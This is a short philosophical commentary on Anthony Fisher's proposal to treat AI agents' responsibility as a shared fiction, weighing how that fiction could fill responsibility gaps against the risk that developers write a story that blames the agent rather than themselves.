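In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Anthony Fisher proposes a way to hold AI agents accountable without believing that they are really responsible. Fisher sketches a view on which talk about AI agents works like talk about characters in a story. When children pretend that the living-room floor is lava, it is true within the game that they mustn't touch the floor. Similarly, it can be true within a fiction that an AI agent is responsible for a harm, although no such agent exists outside the fiction.

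Fisher thinks the pretence is useful as long as everyone knows about it. Patients who understand that an AI nurse is a fictional character may be less likely to treat it as an oracle or become attached to it. The fiction could also fill responsibility gaps by giving people something to hold to account when an agent completes its task but harms someone. It could instead specify that the agent is not responsible, making it clear that the designer, deployer or user is.

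On the stance-based view, by contrast, the agent may really be accountable, though the difference may matter little to a victim. A fictional culprit has no money and can't explain what the people behind it decided. Companies are sometimes called legal fictions too, but under company law they have bank accounts and directors.

A more serious problem is that Fisher leaves it to designers and regulators to work out how the story holds the fictional agent to account. Developers create that agent, and a developer that expects to be sued has an interest in a story that blames the agent. Regulators could deal with this by writing the rules for accountability themselves, so that a named company has to pay real money whenever the agent is responsible within the fiction.
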